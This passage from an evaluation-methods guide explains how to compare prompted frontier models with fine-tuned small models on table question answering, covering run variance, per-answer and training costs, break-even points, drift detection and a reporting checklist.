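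Picking the best run by its test score inflates the result even if all the prompts are equally good. The highest of ten random results is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean, so if the scores have a standard deviation of two points, luck alone adds about three points to the reported score. The evaluator should use the 400 labelled examples set aside for this purpose to choose the prompt and the checkpoint, then report the test score of that choice along with the average and spread of all the runs.

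How many runs are enough depends on how much they vary. With a standard deviation of two points, the 95% interval for the average is

- ±5.0 points with three runs
- ±2.5 points with five runs
- ±1.4 points with ten runs.

Three runs therefore provide little evidence. Five is a sensible minimum, and ten is better if the expected gap is only a few points. Each run of a prompted system should use new demonstrations and, if possible, new wording. Each run of the tuned model should use a new random seed and a new sample of training examples. In the matched comparison, both methods can use the same ten samples, so the evaluator can pair the runs as well as the questions. Liu, Tam and colleagues used five samples of examples and reported the median and interquartile range, which a single bad run can't distort.

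A language model that samples its output also gives different answers to the same prompt. *evalci* (2026), a statistics library for these evaluations, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller suggests asking each question several times and averaging the marks. In his example, where questions are spread evenly from very hard to very easy, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. Even unlimited answers would cut it by only two-thirds. The rest comes from the choice of questions, so five answers to each of 500 questions can't be treated as 2,500 questions.

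Averaging the marks of five answers gives a more precise score for a system that answers once, while taking a vote among them creates a different and usually more accurate system. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to get steadier scores. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can make the average depend more on which questions are in the test.

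Repeating runs is affordable. At the prices in the next part, one run of Claude Opus 5.5 over all 4,344 questions costs about $80, or $40 if the evaluator can wait for the results. For a benchmark of this size, evaluators now rarely need to test on a sample to save money, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-4.

### What each answer costs

The cost of a prompted answer depends on how much text the model reads and writes. If the table and question take up about 700 tokens and each of two demonstrations is equally long, the input is 2,100 tokens. Assume that the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning and answer. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so one answer costs

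2,100 × $4/1,000,000 + 500 × $20/1,000,000 = $0.0184,

or 1.84 cents. More than half of this is for the 500 tokens that the model writes.

Two discounts lower the price. If every request uses the same demonstrations, Anthropic can store them and charge 5% of the normal input price for reading them again. This brings the cost to about 1.31 cents per answer, of which the demonstrations account for only 0.03 cents. Requests that can wait cost half the normal price, or 0.92 cents.

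The tuned Qwen3-8B needs no demonstrations. In January 2026, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, Tinker, charged $0.13 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens for this model, according to skills.sh's *tinker training cost*. At those prices, an answer with 700 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs about 0.03 cents.

Most of the one-time cost is for labels. Suppose each label costs $1, including checking, and the frontier model needs 100 labels for choosing a prompt, while fine-tuning needs 2,000. Fine-tuning then costs $1,900 more in labels. This difference excludes the test labels because both systems need them.

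Training is cheap by comparison. Together AI's *Fine-Tuning Pricing* page gives the number of tokens that the company charges for:

passes × training tokens + evaluations × validation tokens.

If each example is 1,200 tokens long, including a worked solution generated by an open model, three passes through 1,600 examples and three evaluations on 400 examples use 7.2 million tokens. CostBench's *Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing 2026* lists $0.48 per million tokens for LoRA and $1.20 for training all the weights, so one run costs $3.46 with LoRA or $8.64 with full training. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists a similar rate for Qwen3-8B, $0.44 from July 2026. A budget of $100 covers ten runs at any of these prices.

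If fine-tuning costs $2,000 up front, the formula *F*/(*p* − *f*) from the first section gives 2,000/(0.0184 − 0.0003), so fine-tuning becomes cheaper after about 110,000 answers.

This assumes that someone else runs the tuned model and charges by the token. A company may instead have to rent a graphics card around the clock. Together AI charges $5.49 an hour for one H100, a common data-centre card, or about $3,950 for a 30-day month, regardless of how many questions arrive. The tuned model is then cheaper only if the number of questions per month exceeds the monthly rent divided by the price of a prompted answer.

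| How the frontier model is used | Cents per answer | Break-even, tuned model charged by the token | Break-even, rented card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two demonstrations, one answer | 1.84 | 110,000 answers in total | 215,000 a month |
| The same, with stored demonstrations | 1.31 | 156,000 in total | 302,000 a month |
| The same as the first row, at the half-price rate | 0.92 | 224,000 in total | 429,000 a month |
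| Vote among five separate answers | 9.20 | 22,000 in total | 43,000 a month |

The last column leaves out the $2,000 for labels and training, which adds about 4% to the monthly figure in the first row when spread over a year. Together AI charges by the minute and can switch cards off when demand is low, so a company that collects its questions and runs them all at once would pay much less than the full rent.

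These figures are far higher than Liu, Tam and colleagues' estimate that fine-tuning saves computation after about 20 answers. Their estimate left out labels and idle hardware, and assumed that a typical GPT-3 prompt contains 41 demonstrations.

Three assumptions could change the result considerably. The first is the price of a label. At the 9 to 15 cents that Chen and colleagues paid for TabFact claims, the one-time cost would be under $400, and fine-tuning would pay off after about 15,000 to 21,000 answers. At $20 for an expert's label, it would pay off after about 2.1 million answers. Bowyer and colleagues cite a far more expensive case, CUAD, for which law students and lawyers annotated 510 contracts at an estimated cost of $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract.

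The break-even point also depends on the length of the reasoning. If both models wrote 5,000 tokens instead of 500, an answer from the frontier model would cost almost 11 cents and the break-even point would fall to about 19,000 answers. The evaluator should therefore count the tokens during the test, including hidden reasoning if the provider charges for it.

The third assumption is that both systems are equally accurate. If the tuned model gets three more answers wrong out of every 100, its saving of 1.81 cents per answer disappears once a mistake costs more than 1.81/0.03, or about 60 cents. Correcting an error by hand will easily cost that much, so for many users a few points of accuracy matter more than the whole difference in price.

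### When a hosted model changes or disappears

Chen's best result on WikiTableQuestions, 48.8%, came from Codex. OpenAI has withdrawn that model, so other researchers can no longer check the result by running the same prompts. Even when a system's code is public, a newer model is not a substitute. Binder scored nine points lower with GPT-3.5 than with Codex, so someone who reran it on GPT-3.5 might wrongly conclude that the original result was a mistake.

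The two versions of Qwen3-8B don't have this problem, because anyone can keep a copy of the weights. This is another reason to include the small prompted model. If a future researcher reruns it with the published prompts and scoring program and gets the same score, the rest of the set-up is probably the same too.

The evaluator should save every prompt sent to the frontier model and every complete output, not just the scores. Other people can then rescore the outputs with a better scorer, or compare a new system with them question by question, even after the provider has withdrawn the model. Saved outputs don't show how the model would have answered other questions, so nobody can extend a hosted model's result on a private test to new questions once the model is withdrawn.

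The model's exact name also matters. Zhang and colleagues report using gpt-4-1106-preview, which identifies one particular release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists only the undated "gpt-6-astra" as the default version, so the name alone wouldn't reveal a later change. GPT-6 Astra also has five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and a score is hard to reproduce if the level isn't reported. The page gives the model's knowledge cutoff as April 30, 2026, which helps an evaluator find tables that are newer than its training data.

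A provider could also change a model during a long evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* first compares two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference, to see how much variation is normal. An evaluator can do something similar by running 500 questions twice on the first day and again on the last. If only one of the two early runs is right on 30 questions, split 16 to 14, the difference is ordinary noise. If the first and last runs differ in this way on 40 questions, split 32 to 8, McNemar's test gives a z-score of 3.8, and the model has probably changed.

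### What to report

- The exact name of each model, the date of each run, and all settings, including reasoning effort and output limits.
- The number of labelled examples each system used, including those used to choose prompts and checkpoints.
- The full prompts, the format of the tables, any cuts to them, and the tools each system could use.
- Which test items the systems answered, and how many came from each table.
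- The scorer, its tolerance for differences in wording, and its error rate for each system.
- Each score with its 95% interval, corrected for questions that share a table.
- For each pair of systems, how many questions both got right, only one got right (for each system), and both got wrong.
- The number of runs, with their average and spread, and how the evaluator chose the one that counts.
- Tokens read and written per answer, answers per question, the cost of labels and training, and the date of the prices.
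- Every output, in a file that other people can download and score again.
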